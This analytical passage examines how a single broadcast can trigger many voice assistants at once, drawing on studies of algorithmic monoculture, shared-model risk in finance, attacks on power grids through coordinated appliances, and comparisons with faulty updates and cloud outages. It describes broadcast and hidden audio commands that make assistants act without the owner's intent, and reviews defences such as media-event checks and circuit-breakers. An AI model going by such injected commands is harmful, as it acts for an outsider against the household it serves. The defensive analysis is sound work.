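Devices that share a detector can make the same mistake even if the servers have plenty of capacity. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* contrasts agents that each run their own model, where a fault stays local, with agents that share one, where a fault reaches them all. The argument applies to any widely used model, although the monograph's numbers are illustrative and do not come from a real deployment.

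Buying assistants from several companies might provide less variety than it seems. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured how similar their decisions were after removing each model's response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining behaviour was correlated across models, so averaging over any number of them could not reduce its variance below about half that of a single model. More capable models behaved more alike, but sharing a provider made no significant difference.

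The researchers then simulated markets in which language models traded alongside random traders. When the models had accurate information, adding more of them brought prices closer to the asset's true value. When the models all read the same misleading commentary, adding more of them increased the pricing error, which reached five to seven times its level with random traders alone.

An advertisement resembles that commentary, since it gives many machines the same misleading input. But the traders influenced one another through a shared price, whereas a smart speaker in one home does not change what a speaker in another picks up. Ross and colleagues call it an open question whether their results extend beyond finance. The results support the idea that similar models can fail together, but they provide little evidence about how often wake-word detectors do.

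### The cost of relying on one algorithm

Choosing the most accurate system can be right for each user but leave the group worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for a simple model of hiring. Two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate shared algorithm.

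If both firms use the algorithm, they receive the same ranking, including the same mistakes, and the firm that hires second has to take the next name on the list. With its own evaluator, the second firm would get an independent judgement of the remaining candidates, which can be worth more than a small gain in accuracy. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, but both would do better on average if they both used human evaluators.

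Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, extended the model to any number of firms and sources of advice and found a limit to this loss. They proved that when each firm pursues its own interest, the candidates hired have at least half the total value of those hired under the best possible arrangement. The proof assumes, roughly, that each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Without some condition like this, the loss has no fixed limit. The researchers call their answer reassuring, although losing half the value would still be serious. The bound describes the worst case, not a typical one.

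Neither proof applies directly to voice assistants, because households do not compete for the same candidate and a speaker works just as well if the neighbours own the same model. Kleinberg and Raghavan also set out to show that a shared algorithm can do harm in normal conditions, whereas a broadcast is closer to the more familiar worry that one unexpected shock can defeat every copy at once. They trace that worry to farming and computer security.

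Their comparison between accuracy and independence is still useful. Suppose a maker replaces several older detectors with a single better one, which halves the chance of a false wake to 0.5 per cent but doubles $\rho$ to 0.2. With a million devices, the average number of false wakes falls from 10,000 to 5,000, but the standard deviation stays at about 31,500. Customers would be right to prefer the new detector, but server operators would still have to prepare for swings as large as before.

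### Electricity demand

Some linked devices control heating and cooling, so a broadcast could in principle change electricity demand in many homes at once. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) simulated a deliberate attack using many high-power internet-connected appliances, and found that switching them together could destabilise a power grid and cause blackouts.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied in *Not Everything Is Dark and Gloomy*. They modelled a large North American transmission system and paid closer attention to the equipment and procedures that protect it. Attacks could still split the grid or force operators to disconnect some customers, but the protections let the system withstand many kinds of attack without a complete blackout. Both studies found that coordinated demand could do damage, and they differ mainly on how far a disturbance would spread.

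Both assumed that the attacker already controlled the appliances. A broadcast gives much weaker control, because only some of the assistants within earshot would carry out the command. A thermostat may also already be at the temperature in the command. The best-supported case of a broadcast changing a thermostat involves one NPR listener.

Broadcasts have long caused surges in electricity demand. In Britain, viewers of popular programmes put the kettle on during the same break, and grid operators prepare for the surge. The viewers do this without coordinating, which counts against the claim that correlated behaviour by people is "always intentional". *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes that claim as part of its case for treating correlated behaviour by AI agents as a new risk. Operators can plan around television schedules, but they would have no warning of an unexpected command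 to thermostats. Simultaneous triggering could therefore cause systemic harm through electricity demand, but there is little evidence of this for voice assistants.

### Why a broadcast may be easier to contain

It is hard to cause trouble secretly through a broadcast. Thousands of people receive the same recording, the station knows when it aired, and an advertisement normally identifies the company that paid for it. Viewers who notice their assistants responding can alert the station or the assistant's maker within minutes. This should deter most businesses, but it would be less of a deterrent to someone who had broken into a broadcaster's systems. Hidden commands would also be harder for viewers to report.

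Differences between homes, such as the wake word and the distance from the television, also limit the response. Some reduce the number of devices that respond without making the total more predictable. For example, if a recording works only on devices with the default wake word, all of those devices may still respond alike. Conditions that vary randomly from home to home, such as background noise, do more to prevent this.

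Most of the actions reported so far have been minor. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that insurers reserve the word "catastrophic" for losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars or more. If a million devices each completed a $50 order, the total would be $50 million, and the retailer could cancel most of the orders before shipping them. Losses from a broadcast on the scale of any reported case would fall far short of the insurers' threshold.

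Lost money is easier to recover than lost privacy or a sent message. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* argues that detecting and reversing mistakes works well for some harms but cannot deal with those that are both shared and irreversible. For these, it recommends removing the dangerous ability or breaking the link that exposes everyone at once. An assistant's maker could follow the first recommendation by not letting an unverified voice unlock a door. Simultaneous triggering would matter here too, because a locksmith or the police could check one unlocked house but not thousands in the same hour.

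Speakers' dependence on shared servers creates a risk, though those servers can also stop a simultaneous triggering. If every speaker worked entirely on its own, a broadcast could not overload a shared service, but the maker would be unable to detect that thousands of speakers had picked up the same command. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes "circuit-breakers" for AI agents in general, and Amazon's media-event check is already a modest example.

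This defence reduces unwanted actions more than it reduces server load. If a broadcast woke 109,000 devices, the servers might receive audio from all of them before identifying which requests to cancel. The check also reduces privacy, as a Language Log reader pointed out in 2018, because it requires the company to analyse sound from around people's homes.

An overload might disable the check. Basye and Tunstall-Pedoe allow a device to verify a command before or while carrying it out, and in the second case a slow server could send the cancellation too late. But Alexa generally relies on the same cloud service to interpret requests, so servers too busy to check a command may also be too busy to carry it out. A severe overload would then mainly cause a loss of service. A large wave of completed actions would be more likely if the servers kept working but failed to recognise the broadcast.

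### Faulty updates and cloud outages

Large numbers of devices already fail at once for reasons unrelated to sound. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and many of them needed repair by hand. In October 2025 a failure at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, disrupted Alexa along with many unrelated apps and websites. No broadcast trigger has done comparable damage.

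| | Broadcast trigger | Faulty update | Cloud outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | Anyone who can get sound on air | Usually the maker or a supplier | Usually the cloud operator |
| Devices affected | Those within earshot that wake | Those that install the update | Those that need the failed service |
| Typical effect | Unwanted actions | Crashes or incorrect behaviour | Requests fail |
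| What ends it | The sound stops or the maker blocks it | The maker repairs or withdraws the update | The operator restores the service |

Judged only by how many devices they can affect, updates and outages are a larger risk than broadcasts. An outage can affect every device that needs the service, including those in homes without a television, while a broadcast might wake one device in a hundred. A broadcast's direct effect also usually ends with the programme, whereas a device disabled by an update may stay broken until someone repairs it. Spending on reliable servers and careful updates would therefore protect customers against more failures than spending only on preventing broadcast triggers. Extra server capacity would help with both outages and broadcasts.

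A broadcast differs in two ways that such spending does not fully address. Someone outside the company can start it without breaking into anything, as Burger King did. It also makes devices act, whereas an outage mostly leaves lamps, locks and shopping lists as they were. Some of the emails a service sends during the broadcast can remain in other people's inboxes after it has completely recovered from the overload.

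Makers can limit the effects of a faulty update by sending it to a small share of devices first and watching for problems. A broadcaster cannot easily do the same with a national advertisement, but the maker can test an advance copy on a sample of devices if the advertiser supplies one. Gradual updates may also help against broadcasts, because while a fleet is running two versions of a detector, a recording that fools one may not fool the other, which lowers $\rho$.

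The two kinds of failure can also combine. An update might make a detector sensitive to an ordinary phrase but have little effect until a popular programme used the phrase. Small-scale testing could miss the problem if nobody in the test group watched anything containing it.

Reverse stress testing, a method banks use, suits this kind of uncertainty. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* describes it as starting from an institution's own failure and working back to the conditions that could cause it. The maker of a voice assistant would first find out how many simultaneous activations its servers could handle. If the limit were 50,000 and an advertisement could reach 2.5 million homes with the assistant, responses from 2 per cent of those homes would reach the limit. The maker could then search its records for any broadcast that had come close to that share, and test whether overloaded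 servers would delay requests, refuse them or crash.
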